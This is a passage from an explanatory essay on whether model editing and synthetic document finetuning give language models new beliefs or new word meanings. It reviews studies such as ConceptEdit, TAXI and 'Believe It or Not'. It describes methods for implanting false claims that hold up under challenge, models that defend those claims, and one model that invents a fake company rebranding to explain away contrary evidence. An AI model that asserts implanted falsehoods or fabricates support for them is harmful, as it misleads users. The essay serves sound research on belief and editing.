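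One of their 1,545 cases uses a photograph of the actor Jack Webb and an edit that should make the model see Joseph Cotten, another actor. Others do the same with films, places and bands. After each edit, Wu and colleagues asked questions like these:

- With the photograph: "Who is the actor featured in this image?" The answer should now be Joseph Cotten.
- Without the photograph: "Who is the actor Jack Webb?" The answer should not be Joseph Cotten.
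- With the photograph: is the man best known for playing Joe Friday, who was Webb's character, or Holly Martins, who was Cotten's?
- With the photograph: where did the person die? The answer should now be Los Angeles, where Cotten died.

The table gives results for the model LLaVA. "Webb" stands for the person or thing the picture showed before the edit, and "Cotten" for the replacement. "Further training" means ordinary training on the edit, applied to the part of the model named in brackets.

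| Edit | Calls the photograph "Cotten" | Calls Webb "Cotten" in text | Gives Webb's facts for the photograph | Gives Cotten's facts for the photograph | Same answers for other images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.4 | 26.1 | 92.2 | 40.4 | 100.0 |
| MEND (layers 29–31) | 99.0 | 97.2 | 92.1 | 38.8 | 86.8 |
| MEND (layers 15–17) | 98.6 | 59.7 | 92.6 | 43.9 | 97.2 |
| Further training (layer 31) | 99.4 | 99.1 | 72.3 | 33.7 | 24.3 |
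| Further training (layer 5) | 99.5 | 45.1 | 68.8 | 53.4 | 38.7 |
| Further training (projector) | 99.9 | 26.1 | 51.2 | 54.6 | 18.8 |

Each score is the percentage of answer tokens that the model predicts correctly, averaged over the questions. The model is given the correct earlier tokens when it predicts each new one, which is probably why the unedited model scores 26.1 for calling Webb "Cotten". Once it has "Joseph Cot", the rest of the name is easy to predict.

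MEND's edit in the late layers was meant to make a photograph of Jack Webb refer to Joseph Cotten. By the usual measure it was almost perfect, and the model called the man in the photograph Joseph Cotten. But the model also called Webb "Joseph Cotten" in questions without any image, and it still answered questions about the photograph with facts about Webb. The edit seems to have changed a label instead of the picture's reference. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model still recognises Webb in the photograph and has learned to give Cotten's name when asked who Webb is.

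Two features of the tests weaken this conclusion. In the question about Joe Friday and Holly Martins, the old answer was always option A, so a model that preferred A would have scored well before and after the edit. Swapping the options would show whether this happened. The open question about where the person died doesn't have that problem, and MEND's edit didn't improve scores on questions of this kind (40.4 before the edit, 38.8 after). So there is good evidence that the photograph didn't come to stand for Cotten, but weaker evidence that it still stood for Webb.

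The text-only question is also close in wording to the one used for the edit, so a model might have learned to answer "Joseph Cotten" to any question that begins "Who is the actor". This is less likely because MEND did not change most answers to unrelated questions, but the best control would be to ask who some third actor is.

The result is closer to a verbal habit than to a new belief or a new word meaning. The edited model gives a new answer to one question about Jack Webb but keeps its other facts about him. A new belief that Webb and Joseph Cotten are the same man would explain why the model gives Cotten's name for Webb and still associates the photograph with Joe Friday. But someone who believed this should also be more likely to apply what she knows about Cotten to the man in the photograph, and the edited model wasn't. A change in the meaning of "Jack Webb" doesn't fit well either,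 because it would give the model no reason to call the man in the photograph anything new.

Edits to earlier layers worked better, and confusion between the two names rose steadily as Wu and colleagues moved further training to later layers. They suggest that early layers identify the person in the picture and later layers retrieve facts about that person, so a late edit comes after the model has already recognised Webb. Changing only the projector left text-only answers unchanged, but it couldn't have affected them, because a question without an image doesn't pass through the projector. It is more informative that the model also gave fewer of Webb's facts and more of Cotten's for the photograph. However, most answers about other images changed too.

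These edits show that a model can give the required name nearly every time without the intended change of reference. They come from different methods than ROME, so they can't show that ROME also changes labels.

### Believing it under one name and not another

An edited model might say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome but that la tour Eiffel is in Paris. It may still have a new belief about the tower, because people can believe something of an object under one name and not under another. Gottlob Frege raised this puzzle in the nineteenth century with the planet Venus, which has been called both Hesperus, the evening star, and Phosphorus, the morning star. Someone who didn't know that these are one planet could believe that Hesperus is visible tonight and deny that Phosphorus is. She would still have a belief about Venus, and she could understand both names correctly.

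Saul Kripke made the puzzle harder in "A Puzzle about Belief" (1979). Pierre, who speaks only French, hears about a splendid city called "Londres" and sincerely says "Londres est jolie". He later moves to an ugly part of London, picks up English from his neighbours, and says "London is not pretty". He never realises that London and Londres are the same city, and he doesn't take back what he said in French. We would conclude from his French that he believes London is pretty, and from his English that he believes it isn't. Yet Pierre may be an excellent logician, and logic alone would not reveal his mistake. Kripke offered no solution, and thought that our ordinary practice of reporting beliefs breaks down in such a case.

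The model that Hu and colleagues edited differently in Chinese and English is in a position similar to Pierre's. If Pierre's English sentence expresses a real belief about London, a model's answer in one language could also express a real belief, even if its answer in another language contradicts it.

Kripke also showed that the puzzle can arise with a single name. Peter hears separately of Paderewski the pianist and Paderewski the politician, and assumes that they are two men. He believes that the pianist Paderewski had musical talent and that the politician Paderewski didn't, although both beliefs are about the same man. So even a model that put "the Eiffel Tower" in Rome when asked about travel and in Paris when asked about history might have beliefs about the same tower in both cases.

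### Does the model know that the names go together?

One objection to comparing a model with Pierre is that he contradicts himself because he doesn't know that "London" and "Londres" name the same city, and he would change his mind about something if he found out. A capable model can correctly give the French word for cheese and confirm that la tour Eiffel is the Eiffel Tower. If it still gives the tower's two names different locations, its failure isn't like Pierre's.

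It is less clear that the models in these tests knew which names refer to the same thing. GPT-2 may not have known what "fromage" means. The models that Cohen and colleagues tested knew the old fact under the alias, but they may have learned it separately for each name. A more direct check is to have the model supply the aliases itself. *Crawling the Internal Knowledge-Base of Language Models* (2023) does this by prompting a model with a subject's name followed by "is also known as", up to three times. This produces usable names and occasional nonsense.

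A model may correctly say that two names refer to the same thing but not use that knowledge when answering other questions. People sometimes do this too. A reader who knows that George Eliot was Mary Ann Evans, and that Eliot wrote *Middlemarch*, could hesitate when a quiz asks what Mary Ann Evans wrote. We wouldn't say the reader lacked the belief, because she would get the answer as soon as someone reminded her who Evans was.

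A prompt such as "La tour Eiffel is the Eiffel Tower. La tour Eiffel is in the city of" would give the model the same help, but it contains the edited name, which could bring up "Rome" without any reasoning about the tower. Thibodeau's post includes an example from another project, in which a model edited to put the Louvre in Rome completed "Louvre is cool. Barack Obama is from" with "Rome". A fair test would need a control, such as "Tokyo Tower is not the Eiffel Tower. Tokyo Tower is in the city of". If the model answered "Rome" to both prompts, the test would show only that the name triggers the word.

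It would be better to ask the questions separately. *UniEdit* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides much of the material for such a test. Its benchmark of 311,000 entries, built from Wikidata, includes questions that use another name for the edited subject and questions about whether two descriptions refer to the same thing. It can also combine several kinds of difficulty in one question. An experimenter could use questions like these to check before and after an edit whether the model treats "la tour Eiffel" and "the Eiffel Tower" as names for the same tower, and ask for the location under each name in a fresh conversation.

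If the edited model began to deny that the Eiffel Tower and la tour Eiffel are the same tower, that would favour the meaning reading, because learning that the tower had moved is no reason to think that its French name refers to something else. If the model still said that they were the same tower, but put the Eiffel Tower in Rome and la tour Eiffel in Paris, ignorance that the two names refer to the same thing, like Pierre's, couldn't explain the contradiction. A new meaning for "Eiffel Tower" wouldn't explain it either, because a model that used those words for another building in Rome should say that la tour Eiffel is a different tower.

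## What happens when the definition of a word is edited?

If any edit changes what a word means, an edit to its definition should. "A publisher is a company that prints and distributes books" seems to state what "publisher" means, unlike a claim about the Eiffel Tower's location. Researchers could therefore use definition edits to learn what a changed meaning looks like in a model, then look for the same signs after an edit about the Eiffel Tower.

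In practice, edited models usually learn to repeat the new definition and go on using the word much as before.

### Swapping one definition for another

Wang, Mao and colleagues built a benchmark called ConceptEdit for their 2024 paper, *Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models*. They took 452 classes, such as "publisher" and "military person", and 8,767 instances from DBpedia, a public database that arranges things in a hierarchy of classes. DBpedia doesn't define its classes, so they used definitions from Wikidata.

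Each edit gives one concept the definition of another. For example, one edit defines a military person as someone who rides horses in races, which is the definition of a jockey. A second edit defines a military person as a place where people live, a definition taken from a more distant part of the hierarchy.

The researchers edited GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B with ROME, MEMIT and further training of a single layer. They also tried putting the new definition in the prompt. They made one edit at a time and restored the original model before the next.

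Their first special measure, Instance Change, tests whether the word still applies to the same things. After an edit to the definition of "publisher", for example, the model's answer when asked whether Victoria University Press is a publisher should change from "Yes" to "No". The score is the percentage of instances for which the answer changed from "Yes" to "No", minus the percentage for which it changed the other way. The published scores are consistent with testing one instance per concept.

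The second measure, Concept Consistency, tests the definitions that the model writes on its own. GPT-4 compares each one with the new and old definitions and scores it 1 if it is closer in meaning to the new one, −1 if it is closer to the old one, and 0 if it resembles neither. The usual accuracy score is less demanding because the model is given the correct earlier words at every step, so it can score well and still drift from the new definition when it writes freely.

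### Reciting a definition and using a word by it

The table gives results for definitions borrowed from the same part of the hierarchy. The first number in each cell is accuracy on the new definition, and the second is Instance Change, both in per cent.

| Method | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | Llama 2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further training | 69 / 18 | 100 / 19 | 100 / 1 | 100 / 0 |
| ROME | 86 / 23 | 99 / 14 | 92 / 33 | 96 / 11 |
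| MEMIT | 51 / 3 | 100 / 13 | 91 / 31 | 95 / 17 |
| New definition in the prompt | 88 / 4 | 88 / −18 | 89 / 4 | 90 / 0 |

Llama 2 after further training is the clearest case of a model that recites a new definition without applying it. GPT-4 judged 366 of the definitions that Llama 2 wrote freely to be closer to the new definition and 71 to be closer to the old one, but Llama 2 reclassified fewer than 1% of the instances. Such a model would say that a military person is someone who rides racehorses, but still count the same generals as military persons.

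ROME and MEMIT are partial exceptions, since they changed about a third of Llama 2's judgements. These changes are hard to interpret because the test checks only whether old instances leave the category. If "military person" now means jockey, famous jockeys should also enter it. A model that had only become more likely to answer "No" to questions containing the edited word would get the same score as one that had adopted the new definition.

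Llama 2 changed only 4% of its judgements even when the new definition was in the prompt, so a failure to reclassify after an edit doesn't show that the definition failed to get into the weights. The model may not have treated the definition as an instruction about how to answer the next question. The test may encourage this, because every question follows two worked examples, one of which places FrancoAngeli, an Italian publishing house, in the category "publisher". When "publisher" is the edited word, the prompt demonstrates the old use just before the question.

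There is also a simple mechanical explanation. A model can classify Victoria University Press by retrieving what it has stored under that name, including that it is a publisher, and an edit to "publisher" needn't affect this. When Wang and colleagues repeated causal tracing on Llama 2, they found different patterns for definitions than for links between instances and their categories. They suggest this could explain why ROME and similar methods change definitions more easily than those links. People's memorised occupations seem to survive edits to their schools for a similar reason.

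Sometimes an edited model gave a definition that mixed the old and new ones. One edit was supposed to define a beach volleyball player as a candidate for an award or position, but the edited model described someone with the potential to play beach volleyball at a competitive level. It had apparently applied the idea of a candidate to the old subject.

### Many definitions in a row

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) repeated the test in *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing*, making a series of ROME edits to Llama 2 without restoring the model in between. After 20 edits, the model scored 49% on the new definitions and 25% on Instance Change. After 100 edits, the scores fell to 28% and 10%. They conclude that ROME mainly changes the definition and leaves the link between a concept and its instances unchanged.

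The early results support this better than the later ones, because the model eventually lost most of the definitions along with other abilities. After 200 edits, it scored only 10% on the definitions, and its scores on arithmetic problems and logical inference had fallen to zero.

With PRUNE, the method the researchers proposed to limit this damage, the model's score on the definitions fell from 76% after 20 edits to 36% after 200, while its Instance Change score rose from 25% to 32%, the highest in the series. If instances changed because the model was applying the new definitions, fewer should change as it forgets them. Some of the changes are therefore probably due to damage, and this may also be true of the third of instances that changed after single edits.

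Newer methods retain definitions much better than older ones. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that multiplies the weight matrix by an orthogonal matrix, which changes the direction of its outputs but not their length. After 4,000 edits to Llama 3, this method scored 79% on definitions and 99% on ordinary facts. AlphaEdit scored 70% and 90%, while ROME and MEMIT scored zero on both.

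These figures don't show that models resist changes to definitions more than changes to facts. ConceptEdit's definitions average about 13 tokens, while the new object in a factual edit is usually a word or two, so the model has more chances to make a mistake with a definition. Xu and colleagues' main comparison also measures how well models reproduce definitions, not whether they classify things differently after the edit.

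### Changing what kind of thing something is

Part of a definition usually says what kind of thing something is. *TAXI* (Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen, 2024) tests the effects of editing only this part. If an edit makes a cobra a kind of dog, for example, the model's answers should also describe cobras as barking and playing fetch. The researchers made 976 such edits to Llama 2, involving animals, plants, foods, drinks, vehicles and musical instruments, and asked multiple-choice questions about properties the edits didn't mention.

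| | New category accepted | Right answers on properties that should change |
|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 3% | 14% |
| Further training | 98% | 23% |
| ROME | 78% | 43% |
| "Imagine that …" in the prompt | 100% | 47% |
| People | – | 86% |

As with ConceptEdit on Llama 2, further training was better than ROME at making the model repeat the new claim but worse at making it use the claim. ROME's 43% is well above the 25% or so expected from guessing, so the model was doing more than repeating a sentence. It could still have reached some answers by association, just as an edit towards "Rome" may make "Italy" more likely.

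*Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models* (2023) has similar results for single features. Its method, REMEDI, adds a feature to a noun's concept, such as being used for chopping wood. Adding a feature made others that usually go with it much more probable and had almost no effect on unrelated ones. Some of the concept's original features became less probable, perhaps because they conflicted with the new one. A person's idea of a thing would change in roughly this way, though again the cause could be association.

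Some categories are harder to change than others. *How Well Can Knowledge Edit Methods Edit Perplexing Knowledge?* (Ge, Rudzicz and Zhu, 2024) compared 99 specific edits, such as making a British Shorthair a kind of dog, with 99 more abstract ones, such as making a cat a kind of plant. With MEMIT on two GPT-2 models, and with ROME on the larger of them, the new category was less probable after abstract edits than after specific ones. The difference was not significant on GPT-J, or on any model when the edits were made by further training.

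Ge and colleagues explain this difference by how probable the claims were before the edit. The abstract claims were less probable, and in most of their experiments less probable claims were harder to insert. The same was true of ordinary counterfactual claims that had nothing to do with definitions. This explanation is simpler than the idea that "Cats are animals" resists editing because it is part of the meaning of "cat". That idea also fits poorly with the result for "A British Shorthair is a cat", which looks just as much like a matter of definition but was easier to change. Ge and colleagues also measured only the probability of the new category in the edited sentence, which doesn't show how the model went on to use the word "cat".

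### Making "saffron" mean cube

A different kind of weight edit has changed the use of a word more thoroughly. *IWIBench* (von Csefalvay, Doma and colleagues, 2026) gave ten configurations of larger language models access to the weights of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. The larger models could read and rewrite the weights and test prompts, but couldn't train Gemma. One task was to make an uncommon word stand for a familiar concept, such as making "saffron" mean cube. Asked how many flat faces a saffron has, Gemma answered 3 before the edit and 6 afterwards.

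The editing models had not seen any of the nine test questions of this kind. The unedited Gemma got three right, and four of the ten configurations raised this to nine. These four also preserved about 99% of the control answers that Gemma had got right before editing, including those about neighbouring concepts and ordinary referents.

The editing models often worked by copying or blending rows of the embedding matrix, which holds the network's initial vector for each token. If the row for "saffron" becomes similar to the row for "cube", every later layer receives something similar to "cube" whenever "saffron" appears, so answers about faces, corners and edges can all change together. ConceptEdit's edits, by contrast, target only what the model writes after "The definition of publisher is".

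Nine questions are very few, and an edit to a rare word has less established use to overcome than an edit to "publisher" does. A correct answer about faces doesn't by itself show that the word has a new meaning, because a model that believed the spice came in cubes would give the same answer. Asking what a saffron tastes like would help distinguish the two cases.

Changing which word a model chooses is a separate task, and the results were mixed. Some edits made Gemma use an arbitrary label, such as "marble" for negative reviews, in all 112 test cases. But no configuration made it prefer British or American forms, such as "centre" over "center", on more than one question out of four.

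### A publisher that makes television programmes

There are two ways to interpret the main ConceptEdit result. One is that the edit didn't change the word's meaning, because meaning depends on how the model uses a word, and the model learned to recite the new definition but used the word as before. A more effective edit to the definition could have changed the meaning.

The other view is that a definition is just another belief, in this case about publishers. Someone who comes to accept a false definition of "publisher" is wrong about publishers, but still uses the word to mean publisher. On this view, editing a definition doesn't change the word's meaning, so the result is unsurprising.

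Suppose an edit defines a publisher as an organisation that makes and transmits radio and television programmes. Victoria University Press, which publishes books, counts as a publisher under the old definition, and the news channel CNN might count as one after the edit. The table shows what to expect if the model only recites the definition, if it has a new belief about publishers, and if the word has a new meaning.

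| Question | Only recites the definition | Has a new belief about publishers | Uses the word with a new meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is a publisher? | A broadcaster | A broadcaster | A broadcaster |
| Is Victoria University Press a publisher? | Yes | Probably yes | No |
| Is CNN a publisher? | No | Probably yes | Yes |
| Does Victoria University Press make television programmes? | No | Probably yes | No |
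| Where should a novelist send her manuscript? | To a publisher | To a publisher | To a company that brings out books, under some other name |

The middle column is less certain because a believer could respond in two ways. If she is sure that Victoria University Press makes no programmes, she could conclude that it isn't a publisher. She could also think the definition leaves something out, and refuse to count CNN as a publisher.

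Instance Change covers only the second question. The ConceptEdit result can't distinguish recitation from a new belief, because a "Yes" fits both. The best test is to ask whether Victoria University Press makes television programmes. If the model answers yes, the new definition is affecting its beliefs about publishers. If it answers no but still counts the press as a publisher, then either it is only reciting the definition or it has failed to draw a consequence of a new belief. Edited models often fail in that way with ordinary facts.

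Comparison with human speakers gives some support to both interpretations. Many people who use "publisher" correctly would define it badly. We would judge what they mean by the word from which companies they call publishers, and we would also call their definition mistaken, as we would any false belief.

But people can change how they use a word because of a definition. If a contract defines "the Publisher" as a certain television company, a competent reader will apply the word to that company throughout, because she recognises the definition as a stipulation and not a claim about the publishing industry. So definitions are not always just beliefs about the things they define. Models can also follow stipulations to some extent, at least in a prompt. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) got a model to treat "mouse" as "letter"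 without changing any weights.

A definition edit comes with no comparable instruction. Like the edit that puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it doesn't indicate whether it is a stipulation or a claim about the world.

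## Does fuller training produce something closer to belief?

A knowledge edit that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome doesn't specify how it got there or what now stands on the Champ de Mars. Synthetic document finetuning supplies such details. Researchers choose a claim, have a language model write thousands of documents as if it were true, and train another model on them. For the Eiffel Tower, these might include news reports of the move, a guidebook to Rome with the tower's opening hours, and a history of Paris that mentions its departure in passing.

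Models trained like this use the new claim in many tasks where edited models do not, and they often defend it in an argument. This training works less well for claims that contradict basic knowledge.

### A world instead of a sentence

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, begin with a "universe context", a description of a world in which the claim is true. In one example, Kansas voters approve an amendment in August 2022 that removes abortion rights from the state constitution. (They actually rejected it.) The amendment passes by 52% to 48% because of high turnout in rural counties, and a six-week abortion ban follows.

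A language model then lists types of document, such as textbooks and news articles, generates ideas for each type, writes the documents and revises them. This produces 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. The researchers add the same number of ordinary web pages and train the model to predict all this text, much as in its original training. They also put a short marker at the top of each synthetic document, which the model receives as input but isn't trained to predict. Without the web pages and the marker, the model is more likely to bring up the claim where it doesn't belong. For example, one model trained on false claims about a drug for motor neurone disease mentions the drug when asked about careers in healthcare policy.

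A universe context can also settle questions that an edit leaves open. For example, a description of a world where gravity weakens with the cube of distance can specify whether a year on Earth is a different length or something keeps it the same. This deals with part of the problem that Hase and colleagues raised about edits, that a new fact can be true in many different ways.

The variety of the documents also matters. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied the number of different prompts used to generate them. More variety barely changed how the model answered direct questions about the claim, but it greatly improved its use of the claim in other tasks. Apparently, a model can learn to recite a claim from paraphrases alone, as models did with edited definitions, but learns to use it better by seeing it in many settings.

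The size of the weight change seems to matter less. Even rank-one LoRA implanted claims well when the model trained on the documents ten times instead of once. Hase and colleagues also used rank-one LoRA in their artificial world, and their much smaller model inferred almost none of the consequences of its edits. The two experiments differ too much for a close comparison, but a rank-one change doesn't in itself prevent a model from using what it has learned.

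### Measuring the depth of a belief

Slocum and colleagues define belief depth as the degree to which an implanted claim behaves like something the model learned in its original training. They measure whether the model uses the claim in related tasks (generality), whether the claim survives scrutiny and challenge (robustness), and whether the model represents the claim internally the way it represents known truths.

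They tested 24 false claims, which they sorted into four grades of plausibility.

| Grade | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data ends | 5 | The US tariffs announced in April 2025 never took effect |
| Events before it ends | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022 |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
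| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law |

One of the egregious claims is that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F and add olive oil and vinegar to the batter. This is bad advice, but it conflicts with much less of what a model has learned than a new law of gravity does.

The researchers implanted each claim separately in Llama 3.3 70B, using three methods: prompting, direct editing and document training. For prompting, they had Anthropic's Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts (instructions that the model reads before a conversation) and kept the one that worked best. For direct editing, they broke the universe context into single-sentence facts and inserted each one with AlphaEdit.

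### Using the claim

The tests of generality ask for something that depends on the claim without asking about the claim itself. For the cake claim, the model might have to do one of these:

- write the code for a smart oven, or a web page with a recipe
- advise on safety rules about temperature in a commercial bakery
- estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends on how hot their ovens run

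The researchers used another language model to classify each answer as consistent with the false claim or the truth, and excluded answers that were too ambiguous to classify.

Prompting and document training both did well. The models used the implanted claims in practical tasks, except for many of the egregious ones. They also used them when reasoning about questions several steps removed from the claims. For example, the implanted inverse-cube law affected a model's estimate of the chance of finding planets around other stars.

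AlphaEdit did poorly throughout, often implanting one part or consequence of a claim without the rest. Slocum and colleagues found the edits hard to word. For example, "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" leaves unclear which amendment is meant. But if the sentence identifies the amendment, the key that AlphaEdit takes from the end of the subject also carries information about all the words before it, so the edit depends on the wording as well as the subject. Making many differently worded edits for each fact didn't reliably help.

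This result suggests that inserting the facts of an imagined world one by one doesn't connect them. But the test is hard for AlphaEdit, which was designed to change one object at a time, and the result doesn't show that it would fail with a simple fact about the Eiffel Tower.

Some of the success of document training may be memory rather than inference, because the documents state many of the consequences. For example, one model was trained on the claim that traders unconsciously favour prices that match ratios from the Fibonacci sequence. When asked whether finance students should study psychology, it answered yes and cited a researcher called Elena Marconi, brain scans at Stanford and a Swiss hedge fund whose predictions had improved by 23%. All of these details come from the universe context. The model did connect them to a question about a university course, which the AlphaEdit model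 did not. A stricter test would use consequences that none of the documents state.

The cake results fit a new belief better than a new word meaning. If "450°F" had come to mean what "350°F" used to mean, the model would be using a different number for the same heat, and would have no reason to change its advice on burns or its estimate of how fast ovens wear out.

Slocum and colleagues trained models only on English documents, but the models gave answers that fitted the claims just as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean as in English. AlphaEdit's English edits worked much less well in Hindi, Urdu and Chinese, though the two experiments used different models, claims and scoring methods. Still, Slocum and colleagues' result counts against the idea that document training only changes how a model uses some English words.

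### Holding on to the claim under challenge

Prompting did about as well as document training on generality, although a model that follows a prompt may only be complying with it. Robustness tests distinguish the two methods better.

In one test, the researchers told each model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles, then asked about the Kansas vote. The document-trained model still answered that the amendment had passed, while the prompted and edited models answered that voters had rejected it. In other tests, the model had to find the error in a text that asserted the claim, or defend the claim over four turns against a second model that pointed out contradictions. Document-trained models usually kept the claim, except for some of the egregious claims, and sometimes tried to persuade the second model.

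Longer reasoning made little difference. Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens. In one case it noted that 350°F is the common advice for cakes but still chose the implanted figure of 450°F. It changed its position partway through in 10% of cases or fewer. This could mean that the claims were deeply held, or that nobody had trained the model to question its assumptions.

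To check whether the document-trained models were only pretending, the researchers compared them with a model told to pretend a claim was true. The pretending model did well on direct questions but poorly when also told to examine its reasoning. In another test, where a wrong answer would have caused real harm, the pretending model gave up many subtle claims and claims about past events, while the document-trained model more often kept them. When someone is willing to act on a claim even though a mistake would do harm, we usually take that as good evidence that they believe it.

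Resisting correction is, by itself, weaker evidence of belief, since a reasonable person should change her mind when she sees good evidence. The implanted claims held up against contrary evidence much as ordinary knowledge did. The document-trained models often stopped asserting the false claim when a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth. The original model also often stopped asserting the truth when the search returned the false account, to a similar extent for most kinds of claim.

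However, the models did not acquire the claims as a careful reader would. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every document saying that the document was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The notice weakened the model's acceptance of the egregious claims but had little or no effect on the others, although the model could identify the documents as false when asked. Changing the credibility of the documents' sources also made little difference. A person would be foolish to believe 40,000 articles with such a notice, but people do hold beliefs they acquired for bad reasons. These results are therefore evidence about how the model came to its new state, not about whether that state is a belief.

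### What a probe can find

Behaviour might not show what a model takes to be true, so the researchers also used probes. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations. Here it takes the hidden state h at the last token of a statement and computes

p(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

The probe learns the weights w and the number b from statements already labelled true or false. In effect, it finds a direction in the space of hidden states along which true statements differ from false ones.

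Slocum and colleagues trained a standard probe on 200 true and false statements about general knowledge, such as whether a certain airline is a company. They then tested it on pairs of statements about the implanted claims. A claim passed if the probe classified the implanted answer as true and the original answer as false. Claims implanted by document training passed on most topics, except for the most egregious ones.

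But prompting had the same effect on the probe's results, and the prompted models often gave up their claims when challenged. A standard probe therefore can't show on its own that a model has a lasting belief. It may detect what the model is treating as true at that moment, which could include claims it is only going along with. When the researchers told the models to examine their beliefs, the probe's results fell more for prompted claims than for claims learned from documents.

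The adversarial probe is a stricter test because it learns from the implanted claims themselves rather than from general knowledge. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 topics they had not trained it on. They trained a probe to separate truth from falsehood on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each topic. If any single direction marks implanted falsehoods in general, this method should find it.

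The probe could tell most of the false claims from truths. It failed on all the claims about events after the end of the model's original training data, and on three of the five about earlier events. The result for the later events is only a modest success, because the model had no earlier belief to give up and already found many of those claims plausible.

The model may still believe some of the claims that the probe can detect. A probe uses any difference that helps, and the documents are unusual in ways unrelated to truth. For example, they contain many more words that express surprise than ordinary web text does. When the researchers broke the probe's direction down into recognisable features, some concerned false statements, but others responded to whether something was normal or unusual. Similarly, someone who examined your brain might be able to tell facts that once surprised you from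 facts that never did, even if you believed both.

Training itself also leaves traces in a model's activations, as *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports for models trained on false documents about cakes, Roman concrete and other topics. The adversarial test includes implanted true claims partly to stop the probe from relying on such traces, since the true claims went through the same training as the false ones. When Slocum and colleagues left out the true claims, the probe detected more of the false claims about past events.

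The adversarial probe also used a feature that responds to hypothetical questions, such as what would happen if someone threw a baseball at nearly the speed of light. If the model represents an implanted claim partly as a supposition, that is some evidence that it doesn't fully believe the claim. But the feature is one of about 20 the researchers examined, and they don't show that it made much difference.

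### The inverse-cube law of gravity

Slocum and colleagues trained a model on documents in which Newton discovered an inverse-cube law of gravity and published it in 1687. Under that law, doubling the distance between two bodies would reduce the force between them to an eighth, instead of a quarter as in Newton's actual law, and planets would have no stable orbits. The model used the inverse-cube law to solve physics problems, but when the researchers asked it to criticise a text that asserted the law, it correctly called the law false.

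If we interpret the result of training as a belief, it is hard to say which law the model believes. It might believe both, using one when asked to solve problems and the other when asked for criticism. People can also hold contradictory beliefs that come to mind in different situations, which philosophers call fragmentation.

A simpler explanation is that the model believed the new law only weakly. The request for criticism described the text as coming from a model with false beliefs and asked what was wrong with it. Anyone told that a passage contains a mistake will look for the least likely claim, and may pick one they would otherwise have accepted. One could check this by giving the trained model the same instruction with a text that states the correct law. If it also called that law false, the instruction would explain why it rejected the inverse-cube law. If it accepted the correct law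 but still rejected the inverse-cube one, it would be relying on its old knowledge whenever it criticised a text.

The meaning reading explains these results poorly. If "inverse cube" had come to mean inverse square, the model's calculations should give the same results as before training. If "gravity" now named some other force, the model's estimates about distant planets should not have changed. And if the words had a new meaning that made "Gravity follows an inverse-cube law" true, the model should also have accepted that sentence in the text. A defender of this reading could say that the words mean one thing in a physics problem and another in a request for criticism, but nothing else in the results suggests this. It is still unclear whether a claim as basic as the law of gravity helps to fix what "gravity" means or is just very hard to change.

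The contradiction gives the no-content reading some support, since no single belief about gravity fits all the answers. But the answers follow a pattern. The model used one law to solve problems and recognised it as false when criticising a text, and someone who knew this could predict much of what it would do. Making 200 ROME edits to Llama 2 did far more damage, leaving it unable to do arithmetic problems.

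Other egregious claims were fragile too. When the researchers gave models the full true and false accounts side by side and asked which was more likely, the document-trained models mostly did not favour the false account of an egregious claim. Across all 24 claims, the probability that the original model assigned to the false answer predicted how well training would work, accounting for nearly 60% of the variation on most measures. Ge and colleagues found something similar with direct edits.

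### Believing whatever the prompt says

Document training normally requires a new training run for every claim. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train one model to believe any claim placed in a labelled slot in its prompt. They generated documents about thousands of false claims and put each claim in the slot before its document. After training, they filled the slot with a claim the model had never seen. Most of their results come from Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model.

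Before this training, the model acted on unseen claims in 9% of its answers to simple questions. After training on 100 claims, it did so in 65%, and after 10,000, in 86%. A stricter score counts an answer only if the model doesn't cite the prompt as its source, even in its written reasoning. This is meant to exclude models that treat the claim as an instruction.

One test claim was that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995. When asked Apple's age, the trained Qwen model assumed the year was 2023 and answered 28. When asked to explain why Apple's own website gives Cupertino and 1976, a trained version of another model, OLMo-2-7B, made up a 2006 rebranding of the company's headquarters and replied that it had misled people.

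The unseen claims came from the same generator as the training claims, so the model may have learned to accept claims of a familiar style. After training on 4,000 claims, it acted on about 76% of the researchers' own claims without citing the prompt, but on only about 60% of claims from two public datasets, one of them RippleEdits. A larger version, with 27 billion parameters, acted on about 90% of claims, but did so without citing the prompt in at most 20% of cases.

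The claims held up less well under challenge than those implanted by ordinary document training. Sutradhar and Roger had a user tell the model twice that reliable sources contradicted the claim. The trained model still asserted the claim at the end of 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. Extra training that rewarded the model for not mentioning the prompt raised the rate to 55%. But the researchers note that such training could teach a model to stop mentioning the prompt without strengthening its belief in the claim.

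They therefore looked inside the model with a tool that translates its middle-layer activations into words. At each position and layer, they counted how many of the ten strongest words were ones like "false" or "mistaken". In the original model, the average count just after a false claim was 0.53, compared with 0.007 after a true one. In the trained model, it was 0.013 after false claims and 0.010 after true ones.

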